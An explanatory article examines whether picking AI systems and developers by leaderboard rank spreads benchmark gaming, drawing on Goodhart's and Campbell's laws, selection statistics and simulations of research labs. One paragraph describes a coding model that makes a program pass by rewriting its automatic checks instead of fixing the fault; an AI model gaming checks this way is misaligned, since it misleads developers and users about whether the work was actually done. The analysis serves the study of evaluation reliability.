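# Does choosing AI systems and developers by leaderboard rank favour those that game the metric?

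## Who chooses AI systems by leaderboard rank, and what counts as gaming?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on one or more tests, called benchmarks. Laboratories, investors, buyers and governments can use leaderboards to decide which systems to adopt and which developers to back. If part of a score comes from effort aimed at the test, repeatedly choosing by rank may spread that practice, and users may pass over systems that score lower but do the work they need better. Whether this hypothesis holds depends on how closely the test tracks that work and on what later developers adopt from the winners.

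Suppose two companies sell language models that fix software bugs. Model A fixes 70 of 100 new bugs from a customer's own code, and model B fixes 62. On a public test of 100 bugs, A also fixes 70, but B fixes 74 because its developer spent a month training it on the kinds of bugs in the test. B therefore ranks first. A customer who buys by rank gets eight fewer fixes per hundred bugs, and A's developer has a reason to spend the next month training for the test too.

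### Three levels of selection

Selection here means keeping, funding, buying or copying some competitors and dropping others. It can happen to AI systems at three levels.

Engineers inside a laboratory carry out many training runs and keep the ones that score well. The next model inherits the weights from those runs (the numbers that training adjusts), or the data and settings that produced them. Developers also compete with one another for users, staff and money, and a high rank may help them get all of these. A winning developer's methods spread when its engineers change employer, when rivals copy them, or when the developer grows. Buyers choose among finished products, and the chosen product's design carries over into its maker's next release and competitors' imitations.

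The levels affect each other, since sales fund training runs. But people at one level see little of the others. The customer in the example sees B's score and perhaps its price, but can't see which runs B's developer discarded or why.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, a critic of most leaderboards, wrote in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (2025) that high positions were worth real money to vendors, especially from investors, but he gave no figures. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two benchmark results that affected interest in the whole field. In 1987, the first speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the most advanced AI methods did no better than plain statistics, which contributed to a long period of low interest and scarce funding. Interest returned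 after an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012.

Both episodes are more about rival approaches than rival companies, so they are only indirect evidence about how investors pick a laboratory. The ImageNet episode is also a reason not to distrust all scores, because the people who followed that result moved towards methods that later transformed the field.

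### Capability, proxy and gaming

Capability is how well a system does the work that the test stands for. In the example, it is the number of repairs per hundred of the customer's own bugs. A proxy is a measurable quantity, such as a test score, that people use in place of the quality they care about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a formal model of the relation. A "regulator", meaning anyone who chooses by a metric, has a true goal *G* but knows too little to act on it directly, so the regulator uses a proxy *M* and accepts only options for which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. A customer who buys whatever ranks first is a regulator whose threshold is the top score.

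Metric gaming is any practice that raises a score more than it raises the capability the score stands for, with or without intent. Suppose B's month of special training raised its score from 62 to 74 but did not improve the repairs that customers get. All twelve points are then gaming. If B's repairs on customers' bugs had also risen to 74, the training would have been ordinary good engineering. Real cases will often fall in between. If repairs had risen by four points, only four of the twelve points added to the score would reflect capability.

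Under this definition, nobody can tell gaming from improvement by the score alone. That takes a second measurement, closer to the actual work, and people usually consult a leaderboard because they don't have one.

Luck does not count as gaming under this definition. A model can score above its capability because the questions happened to suit it, even if no one did anything to inflate the score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, even when all the competitors are honest.

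Four practices account for most of what critics have in mind.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For instance, a developer who gathers text from the web may unknowingly collect a forum page where someone has posted the test's answers.

Training on the test task means preparing a model for a test's format and type of question without using the test items themselves. For example, a model might practise on thousands of four-option multiple-choice questions before an exam in that format. B was trained this way for a month. A model that had memorised the answers would do worse on new questions in the same format, but B would do just as well.

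Selective submission means testing several variants privately and publishing only the best result. Reiter, summarising an analysis by Singh and colleagues, reports that large vendors did this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The practice can raise a developer's score by chance alone. If a developer submits ten equally capable variants, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the best score will on average be about fifteen points above the variants' true level.

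The last practice is when the model itself cheats during a test. For example, a coding model asked to make a faulty program pass its automatic checks might rewrite the checks instead of fixing the fault. This raises the model's score, though its developer may not have wanted or noticed the cheating.

None of the four requires a dishonest developer. Contamination can happen by accident when the training data is very large. Many engineers would call trying ten versions and releasing the best one product development, and training on the test task may look like thoroughness. Motives are also hard to establish from outside. For example, SWE-bench tests whether models can resolve real issues in public software projects. OpenAI introduced a modified version, SWE-bench Verified, and Reiter suspects that the company picked the modifications that most favoured its own models, though he grants that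 the changes make sense and deal with real problems in the original. A reader cannot settle what OpenAI intended, and suspicion about its motives doesn't show whether the changes lifted its scores by more than its models' capability warranted, which is what matters here.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Concern about how measures fare when people use them for decisions long predates AI leaderboards. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" (as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant), and the more it will tend to distort the processes it is meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. In a school, for example, a test can lose its value as a measure and the teaching can also get worse.

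Campbell's own examples include an experiment in Texarkana that closely resembles the AI case. Private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but Campbell added that people were still debating whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar items from other tests. Teaching the answers corresponds to contamination in AI. Coaching on similar items corresponds to training on the test task, and opinion about whether that is acceptable for AI models is no more settled.

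Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances would explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

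Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and Campbell conceded that his own evidence was mostly anecdotal. Part of the pattern Goodhart described might have appeared even if nobody had reacted to the targets. The banks had picked whichever relationship looked best in past data, and a relationship that looks best partly by luck will probably hold less well later.

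Neither law specifies how fast or how far a measure degrades, or under what conditions. A leaderboard that became a tenth less useful as a guide over ten years would fit both laws, as would one that became useless within a month. Campbell noticed that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune, and he urged researchers to find out why.

Later theory has begun to address how large the distortion is. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, study a prediction formula that is fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their inputs at a cost. Let *b* be the amount by which the prediction rises for each unit of some input, and let a shift of *m* units cost the person *km*²/2. If the person values each point of prediction at one unit, the net gain is *bm* − *km*²/2, which is greatest when *m* = *b*/*k*.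 The prediction then rises by *b* times *m*, or *b*²/*k*, with no change in the thing it predicts. Summed over all the inputs, the distortion is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is Hennessy and Goodhart's result for quadratic costs. Doubling the weight on an input quadruples the distortion that comes through it, while doubling the cost of manipulation halves it. They also find that the usual statistical remedies, which shrink the weights, are the wrong ones if the cost depends on the percentage change in an input instead of the absolute change. So even in a very simple setting, the damage depends on the scoring rule and the cost of manipulation, neither of which is covered by general laws like Campbell's and Goodhart's.

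### Selection and deliberate response

A measure can become unreliable in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is evolution by selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out its requirements in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the requirements.

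The argument does not require genes. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applies the same three conditions to research methods. Scientists differ in their habits, some habits produce more publications and therefore more jobs, and students pick up habits from their supervisors and from successful people in their field. For AI developers, the conditions are that they differ in how much of their score comes from gaming, that their rank affects whether they survive or are copied, and that their methods are passed on.

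Selection makes gaming more common only if all of these conditions hold. If every developer inflated its scores by the same amount, the scores would mislead but the ranking would still be right, and selection would have no differences in gaming to act on. If nobody acted on rank, a gamed score would flatter its developer but do no harm. If methods did not pass from one generation of models to the next, customers might pick the wrong winner every year, but gaming would not increase over time as a result.

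Selection does not require anyone to act strategically. Smaldino and McElreath compare it to the evolution of the giraffe, whose neck grew longer because long-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, without any giraffe having to stretch. Suppose B's developer had never looked at a leaderboard, and its engineers had trained B on small, tidy bugs because they enjoyed that kind of puzzle. B would still rank first, the company would still receive money, and the engineers it trained would still carry the habit elsewhere.

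The other route is a deliberate response to incentives, in which A's developer sees the table, works out why B is ahead and changes its own practice. Goodhart considers his law close to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their behaviour when the method of controlling them changes, because they now have a reason to meet the target. He adds that those who set a target often want to show that it is being met, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. An organisation that has chosen its AI supplier by rank could be in that position.

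Deliberate response can change every developer's conduct within weeks, without any company entering or leaving the field. Selection can shift average conduct even if no developer changes what it does, because some developers grow and others shrink. The two also call for different remedies, because a code of conduct might restrain a developer who games knowingly but would do little about a habit that developers sincerely regard as good practice. Copying falls between the two, since a laboratory may deliberately adopt a leader's whole training recipe without knowing which part of it raised the score.

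Formal models differ in whether they include selection, responses to incentives, or both. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated scientists never cheat and do not respond to incentives, so any decline in their methods has to come from selection. Game-theoretic models of leaderboards typically focus on incentives instead, with a fixed set of developers who each choose how much effort to put into the test. Some simulations include both, which makes it harder to tell which one produced the result.

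## How can picking the top scorers favour gaming when scores also measure capability?

A buyer who takes the top scorer on a reasonably good test will usually get a system of above-average capability. The same buyer will usually get above-average gaming as well, since a point counts the same on a leaderboard however a developer came by it. How much of each the buyer gets depends on how the score divides up:

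score = capability + gaming + noise

Capability, gaming and noise are all measured in points. Capability and gaming are defined as before, and noise is luck, which averages out to zero across systems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly separates exam-oriented competence from the ability that remains once contamination is removed. Outsiders see only the total, so the worked examples below use illustrative numbers.

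### One round of selection

Suppose capability and gaming vary independently across a large field of systems. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores contain no noise. A funder backs the top 10% by score. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Plant and animal breeders call this figure the selection intensity, and Walsh (2023) tabulates it for a range of cutoffs in *Short-Term Selection Response*.

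The variances of independent quantities add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The winners' average score is therefore 1.755 × 1.414, or about 2.48, above the field's. Capability and gaming contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the winners are about 1.24 above average in each. If the funder could rank on capability alone, the winners would be 1.755 above average in capability and average in gaming.

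So the leaderboard does help the funder, who gets 71% of the gain in capability that a perfect test would have given. But the funder has also picked a group that games the leaderboard unusually heavily, and anyone who copies the winners' methods will copy some of the gaming.

If the parts of the score are independent, the winners' lead in each part is 1.755 times that part's variance, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If gaming has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, its variance is 0.25, and the winners are about 1.57 above average in capability and 0.39 in gaming. Halving the spread of gaming therefore cuts its share of the winners' lead from a half to a fifth. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the original example lowers the winners' lead in capability and in gaming to about 1.01 each.

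Independence is a strong assumption, since capability and gaming could be correlated positively or negatively. If better teams also tend to game more, with a correlation of 0.5, the winners' lead in capability rises from 1.24 to about 1.52. If time spent on the test reduces time spent on real improvement, and the correlation is −0.5, the lead falls to about 0.88. These calculations treat each team's effort as fixed, but in practice competitors choose it.

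### How the more capable systems drop out of sight

In the example with equal spreads, a system needs a score of about 1.81 above average to reach the top tenth. A system with a capability of 1.75, which is typical of the most capable tenth, and an average amount of gaming just misses, while one with a capability of 0.5 and gaming of 1.5 gets in. Only about 47% of the most capable tenth of systems make the top tenth by score. If gaming varies half as much as capability, about 68% do.

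The funder may never notice the loss, because people try out the systems they have shortlisted and have little reason to go back to the ones they turned down. Even a careful check of the winners would be reassuring, since they are better than the average system. The funder would have to test some of the rejected systems on real work to find out what it had missed.

Mistakes are most likely where scores are close. If two systems from the same example differ by one unit in score, the chance that the lower scorer is more capable is about 31%. If they differ by only 0.2, the chance is about 46%, so the ranking is hardly better than a coin toss. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) derives this type of probability for a different problem, in which a set of benchmarks leaves some abilities unmeasured. There too, the risk of a reversed order falls as the score gap widens and rises with the spread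 of the unmeasured abilities.

### Equal and unequal gaming

Gaming distorts a ranking only when some developers do more of it, or gain more from it, than others. If it raises every score by the same amount, the order of the systems stays the same, however large that amount is. Equal inflation can still hurt a buyer who takes scores at face value and needs a system that fixes at least 70 bugs in 100.

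*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) measured this difference for contamination by comparing 47 public models' answers to the original questions of four benchmarks with their answers to paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording, while a model that has the skill should do about equally well on both. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

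The method can detect uneven contamination. Two of the models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 and 10 places on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, when the paraphrases replaced the originals. Xiao and Cheng also simulated giving half the models an unfair advantage on half the questions, and the ranking changed little until the advantage reached about 16 percentage points. Among the public models, the uneven part of contamination was zero at the median and 3.5 points at the 95th percentile.

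This is good evidence that contamination left the broad order of those models intact. But the models are old, from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and three places matter a lot to a developer hoping to be first. The comparison also cannot detect training on the test task, because such training helps a model equally with the original and a paraphrase.

Some evidence suggests that models differ in how much of this preparation they have had. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on GSM8K than on MathQA, a related mathematics benchmark. The two rankings became much more similar once every model had received the same kind of preparation before the test, as one would expect if some models had been better prepared than others beforehand.

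Uneven errors can arise without gaming. *Position* (2025) tested seven small open models on eight tasks with reworded questions. Some models scored higher on the original wording than on the reworded versions and others scored lower, and the direction could change from task to task. On one task, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original questions but lost to it on the reworded ones.

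### Repeated rounds

A single round of selection picks out gamers but does not create any, so gaming spreads only if later teams inherit it.

Suppose there are only two types of developer. Honest developers have a capability of 70 and score 70. Gamers have a capability of 65, but gaming adds eight points, so they score 73. Because gamers rank higher, new teams copy them 1.2 times as often as they copy honest developers, and they copy the whole approach, weaker engineering included. Gamers start as 5% of the field. Each round multiplies the ratio of gamers to honest developers by 1.2, with these results:

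| Round | Share of gamers | Mean score | Mean capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70.15 | 69.75 |
| 10 | 25% | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| 20 | 67% | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 93% | 72.8 | 65.4 |

The mean score goes up in every round while mean capability goes down. Someone who followed only the leaderboard would see slow, steady progress. No developer in the example changes its behaviour, so the whole effect comes from which developers get copied.

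How fast gamers spread depends heavily on the copying advantage, and the value of 1.2 is arbitrary. At 1.2, gamers make up half the field after about 16 rounds. At 1.05 they would need about 60, by which time people might well have replaced the test. The fall in capability would also be harder to spot in a field that was improving for other reasons. If every team's capability also grew by half a point per round, mean capability after 30 rounds would be about 80.4. It would have been 85 if all the developers had been honest, but nobody would know that figure.

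Capability falls here because the example assumes that gamers give up five points of capability for eight points of gaming. The one-round example had no such trade-off, and its winners were above average in both capability and gaming. If later teams had copied those winners, both averages would have risen. Evidence that gaming is spreading therefore does not by itself show that systems are getting worse.

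### The Price equation

Biologists have a general way to keep track of such changes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains an equation that George Price worked out while studying evolutionary theory in London:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is any numerical trait, such as points of gaming, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A team's relative fitness, *w*, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the field's average. Δz is the difference between a team's own trait and that of its copies. In words, the change in the average equals the covariance between success and the trait, plus the average change during copying, weighted towards teams that leave more copies. Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the other part the transmission term.

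In the first round of the two-type example, copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero and, as *The Price Equation Program* notes, the total change equals the covariance. For gaming, the covariance is about +0.075 points, raising the field's average gaming from 0.40 to 0.475. It is about −0.047 for capability and about +0.028 for the score, which is the sum of gaming and capability.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict whether gaming will spread on any actual leaderboard. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and he replies that this is worth knowing for someone learning the game. The equation is useful for leaderboards because it separates whether heavier gamers do better from how much of their gaming survives in the teams that copy them, and researchers could measure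 each independently.

Gaming declines whenever the two terms add up to less than zero. This can happen when gamers do worse than average. If success rises in proportion to score, selection lowers average gaming only when each extra point of gaming goes with a loss of more than one point of capability. The gamers in the example lose five points of capability for every eight points of gaming, so they spread. If they had lost nine, they would have scored 69 against the honest developers' 70 and become less common, even without policing.

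Gaming can also die out while it still improves a developer's rank, if enough of the teams that copy gamers don't end up gaming themselves. Suppose some of these teams become honest developers in every round, perhaps because the trick was hard to reproduce. With a copying advantage of 1.2, gaming disappears in the long run if more than one in six of the teams copying gamers become honest. If only one in ten do, gamers settle at 40% of the field. In both cases, the test stays gameable and gamers still outrank honest developers in every round.

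### When stronger selection backfires

In the one-round example, a funder gets better systems by being choosier. Backing the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the winners' lead in capability from about 1.24 to 1.88, and their lead in gaming rises by the same amount. But being choosier can lead to worse systems if selection is repeated over many generations and luck plays a large part in the score, or if a few systems have enormous errors.

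*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models many generations of selection with a noisy score. In each generation, *N* individuals are born, and the *K* with the highest scores become the parents of the next. A child inherits its parent's true quality, altered by a random mutation. Its score is its true quality plus a new random error, which it does not pass on. The probabilities of large mutations and errors fall at least exponentially with their size.

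The strictness of selection in the model is γ = log *K* / log *N*, so that a lower γ means fewer parents. The other parameter, μ, is the spread of mutations divided by the spread of the errors. Talyigás and colleagues found that, when errors vary more than mutations, quality improves fastest at an intermediate strictness. For mutations and errors that both follow a Laplace distribution (a sharper peak than the bell curve and fatter tails), the best value in a very large population is

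γ_c = *k*/(*k* + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − *k*μ)), where *k* is 1/μ rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose the errors vary three times as much as the mutations, so that μ is 1/3. Then γ_c is 1/2, and the best number of parents is the square root of the population, or 100 out of 10,000. According to their formula, keeping only the top 10 or as many as the top 1,000 would halve the speed of improvement. These figures are rough for a population of that size, because real populations approach the theoretical limit very slowly.

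When selection is stricter than the threshold, the cutoff lies above the true quality of even the best child, so no child can reach it without a lot of luck. There are so few of the very best children that probably none of them is lucky enough, but some of the many merely good children are. The best child in each generation therefore almost never becomes a parent. Talyigás and colleagues call this "selection of the luckiest". When selection is weaker than the threshold, the best child almost always becomes a parent, which they call "selection of the fittest". If the errors vary less than the mutations, selection of the luckiest does not occur in the model, and stricter selection always speeds up improvement.

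The theoretical analysis covers the Laplace case, and simulations with normal distributions gave a similar pattern. The step from random individuals to the smooth equations behind the formula is heuristic in this work, but *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection* (Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás, 2025) proves it for a closely related model.

A laboratory that launches thousands of training runs and builds on the few with the best scores is in a roughly similar position. Publishing the best of many private variants exploits the same kind of luck, but in a single round. In the theoretical model, selecting the luckiest still improves quality, but more slowly than is possible. The errors in that model vanish with each generation, whereas a gamed training recipe carries over to the next AI system. The two-type example is therefore a better guide to gaming that later teams inherit.

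Very large errors in scores can do harm in a single round of selection. Suppose 1,000 systems have capabilities that average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and ten of them, no better or worse than the rest, have memorised much of the test and gain 30 points. A funder who backs the top 100 gets the ten memorisers and 90 good systems, with an average capability of about 68. If the funder backs only the top ten, almost all of them will be memorisers, and their average capability will be about 60, which is what choosing at random would give.

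El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens in general. In their main model, a proxy equals the true goal plus an independent error. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers weakens extremely slowly as selection tightens. The outcome is much worse when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors far more common than a normal distribution would. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal among those selected first rises, then drops back to what random choice would give. During that drop, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

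Their rule of thumb for errors of this kind is that if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing more narrowly than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A funder would need to know how a leaderboard's errors are distributed before applying these figures to it. When the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. If the goal does, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the very top. In one example where the error had the thicker tail, selection became harmful only when narrowed to about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule of thumb would suggest one in 256.

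*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two related results about accepting only options that score above a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the accepted options approaches that of the whole field as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

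Selecting by score is more likely to go wrong when the errors in scores persist than when they change each round. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with an even chance of being highly skilled. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, which it drew on entry and kept. In every period the worst-performing 10% left, and new firms with the same even chance of skill replaced them. The skilled share rose over time when luck was normally distributed. When luck came from a distribution that often produces extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, and firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. But when every firm drew fresh luck in each period, the skilled share kept rising, even with the extreme distribution, because a firm then had to pass many separate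 tests. Gaming a fixed benchmark is more like luck that lasts, since the same method will work again next time.

It is still unclear how often real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. They warn that future sources of reward may be different, and that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. On a test marked out of 100, no error can exceed 100 points, so errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. But the ten memorisers needed an error of only 30 points each, because that was six times the standard deviation of capability in their field.

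## What do evolutionary models of research labs show?

The two-type example assumed that new teams copy gamers more often than honest developers. In Smaldino and McElreath's model of academic science, this advantage arises from how labs work. Labs that take less care publish more, and new labs copy those that publish most, so care declines even though no lab cheats. In a rival model built on the same framework, pressure to publish can also keep labs careful.

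### How the simulation works

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs, each with three traits. Power, *W*, is the probability that the lab gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true. It covers the whole investigation, not only the statistics. Effort, *e*, is the care the lab takes to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. The replication rate, *r*, is the probability that the lab retests a published claim instead of testing a new one.

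Each time step runs as follows:

1. Each lab starts a study with probability *h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*). Careful studies take longer, so more effort means fewer studies.
2. The lab picks a hypothesis. One in ten new hypotheses is true.
3. The lab tests it. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability *W*. A false one does so with probability α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), the false-positive rate.
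4. The lab tries to publish. Journals take every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, but they take replications whatever the outcome.
5. The program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest.
6. It draws ten labs again and copies the one with the largest accumulated pay-off, which comes mainly from publications. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, and each trait that can evolve has a 1% chance of a small random change.

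All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes α equal to 0.8/16, or 5%. Of 1,000 studies of new hypotheses, 100 test true ones and yield 80 positive results, and 900 test false ones and yield 45. So 36% of the published findings are false. The table gives the same calculation for less careful labs that do no replications.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | New findings per step | Share of findings that are false |
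|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 27% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

Cutting effort from 75 to 1 raises a lab's output almost ninefold. Faster work accounts for a factor of 1.6, and extra false positives account for the rest. The low-effort lab also publishes more true findings, 0.08 per step against 0.05, because it works faster and effort doesn't affect statistical power in this model. But its false findings outnumber its true ones by more than seven to one, and readers can't tell them apart.

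Inherited changes are far smaller than the steps in the table. A lab whose effort drops from 75 to 74 publishes about 0.6% more. The decline comes from such advantages adding up over many generations, and each simulation ran for a million steps.

### The decline of care

Smaldino and McElreath first held effort constant and let power evolve, with no replication. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so labs declared every hypothesis true. They acknowledge that no real field would tolerate this. They then fixed power at 0.8, as if institutions enforced it, and let effort evolve. Effort fell and false discoveries rose, as the table suggests.

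They expect this result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort increases output, though they did not vary all the assumptions systematically. The result doesn't depend on copying only the most productive labs. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) let every lab reproduce in proportion to its publications, and the outcome was only slightly less dramatic.

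The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples. The result is consistent with selection sustaining poor methods, but it doesn't show methods getting worse, which happens in the simulation. High costs or misunderstanding could also keep studies small. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

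### Why replication did not stop it

Scientists usually catch false findings by repeating studies, so Smaldino and McElreath tested replication under favourable conditions. Labs could always publish a replication, which earned half as much as a new finding. If someone else failed to replicate a lab's finding, the lab lost 100 times what the finding had earned, more than most labs would earn in a lifetime. When the researchers forced labs to spend 25% or 50% of their studies on replication, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

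To find out why, they ran a simpler version without evolution. Half the labs had an effort of 75, and the other half had an effort of 15, which gives a false-positive rate of 20%. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average. But the highest pay-offs still went to careless labs that had not been caught, and the evolutionary model copies the labs with the highest pay-offs.

Suppose five of the ten labs in a draw are careless, and each careless lab has a 70% chance of being caught. The chance that at least one escapes is 83%, and a lab that escapes will probably have the most publications of the ten. A penalty can therefore make labs worse off on average for being careless and still leave careless labs as the parents of the next generation.

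The formulas also imply that careless labs do careless replications, which weakens replication as a check. If every lab has an effort of 75, about 47% of attempts to replicate a published finding fail. If every lab has an effort of 1, only about 32% fail, even though far more of the findings are false. This is because a careless replication confirms a false claim two times in three. The simulation is based on the mathematical model in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015), which had already found that whatever makes first findings unreliable makes replications unreliable too.

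### A coding error and its correction

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an attempt to replicate the model. The replication team rewrote it in another programming language from the published description, without first looking at the original code. Smaldino and McElreath joined only later, to discuss the results. Four of the five sets of simulation results matched the originals, including the findings that effort declines and that enforced replication doesn't stop it.

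The exception was the simulation in which effort and the replication rate evolved together. In the original, the replication rate rose slowly from 1% to about 8%. In the new version, it rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. Because of a bug in the original program, labs inherited their own replication rates but always acted on the initial 1%. The slow rise to 8% was an artefact, since random changes could raise the rate freely but could not push it below zero.

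The boom in replication makes sense given the pay-offs. A replication earns half a point for certain, whereas a new study by a lab at effort 75 has only a one-in-eight chance of earning a point. Journals in the model accept any replication, so labs gain nothing by doing one carefully and gain time by doing it badly. Effort therefore falls during the boom. Once it drops below about 4, more than half of all new studies give positive results, and new research pays better again. (This threshold follows from the formulas if one ignores what labs gain or lose when others replicate their work.)

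Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, acknowledged the bug, along with a reversed order of death and reproduction in the code and two misprinted effort values. Their main conclusion stands, as the false-positive rate still ends up at about 67%, but the role of replication changed. In the original account, effort fell despite a modest rise in replication, whereas in the corrected one it initially fell because selection favoured quick, careless replications. An AI evaluator who earned a fee for each check, regardless of quality, would also be tempted to work quickly and carelessly.

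### When competition rewards care

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, start from the same model but let effort improve a lab's choice of hypotheses. A lab that reads widely or works out its theory before testing anything is more likely to test something true. Its share of true hypotheses is

P(true) = (*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)) / *e*,

which rises from *b*₀ at the minimum effort of 1 towards *b*₁ as effort grows. Stewart and Plotkin also change the formulas for positive results:

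P(positive, if true) = *Ve* / (1 + γ(*e* − 1))

P(positive, if false) = (*V*/θ) × (1 + (θ − 1)*e*) / (1 + (θ − *V*)(*e* − 1))

*V* is the efficacy of the lab's methods, and it always evolves to its maximum of 1. A lab with *V* = 1 that makes the minimum effort calls every hypothesis true. As its effort increases, its true-positive rate approaches 1/γ and its false-positive rate approaches 1/θ, the lowest the field's techniques allow. As before, a lab publishes only positive results, and effort slows it down.

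The table shows how theory affects the number of findings that a lab publishes per step. It uses values from Stewart and Plotkin's simulations (*b*₀ = 1%, *b*₁ = 25% and θ = 25) and the earlier cost of effort. For simplicity, γ is 1, so effort does not reduce true positives.

| Effort | If 25% of hypotheses are true at any effort | If finding true hypotheses takes effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
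| 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

When labs get good hypotheses without work, every reduction in effort raises output, so effort falls to its minimum. When good hypotheses take work, output has a second peak at an effort of about 7, where a lab's false-positive rate is under 5%. If a lab at this peak reduces its effort slightly, it tests more false hypotheses, still recognises most of them as false, and so publishes less. This explains Stewart and Plotkin's most surprising result, that labs that must work for good hypotheses end up doing better science than labs that get equally good ones without work.

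The system therefore has two stable outcomes, and a field's starting point determines which one it reaches. For the values of *b*₀ and *b*₁ above, and without replication, Stewart and Plotkin found that the good outcome exists only if the lowest achievable false-positive rate is no more than about 8%. Better theory or a little replication relaxes this limit. Imposing replication as a policy lets a field reach the good outcome from more starting points, although replication alone never produces it. When labs choose how much to replicate, high levels of replication can return the field to the bad outcome.

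They draw four conclusions from this. Fields should develop theory that lets researchers tell strong hypotheses from weak ones, though this takes effort. They should not rely on replication alone. Different fields need different mixtures of theory and methods, since good methods can make up for mediocre theory to a point. Bad science is always a danger, because the low-effort outcome remains stable everywhere.

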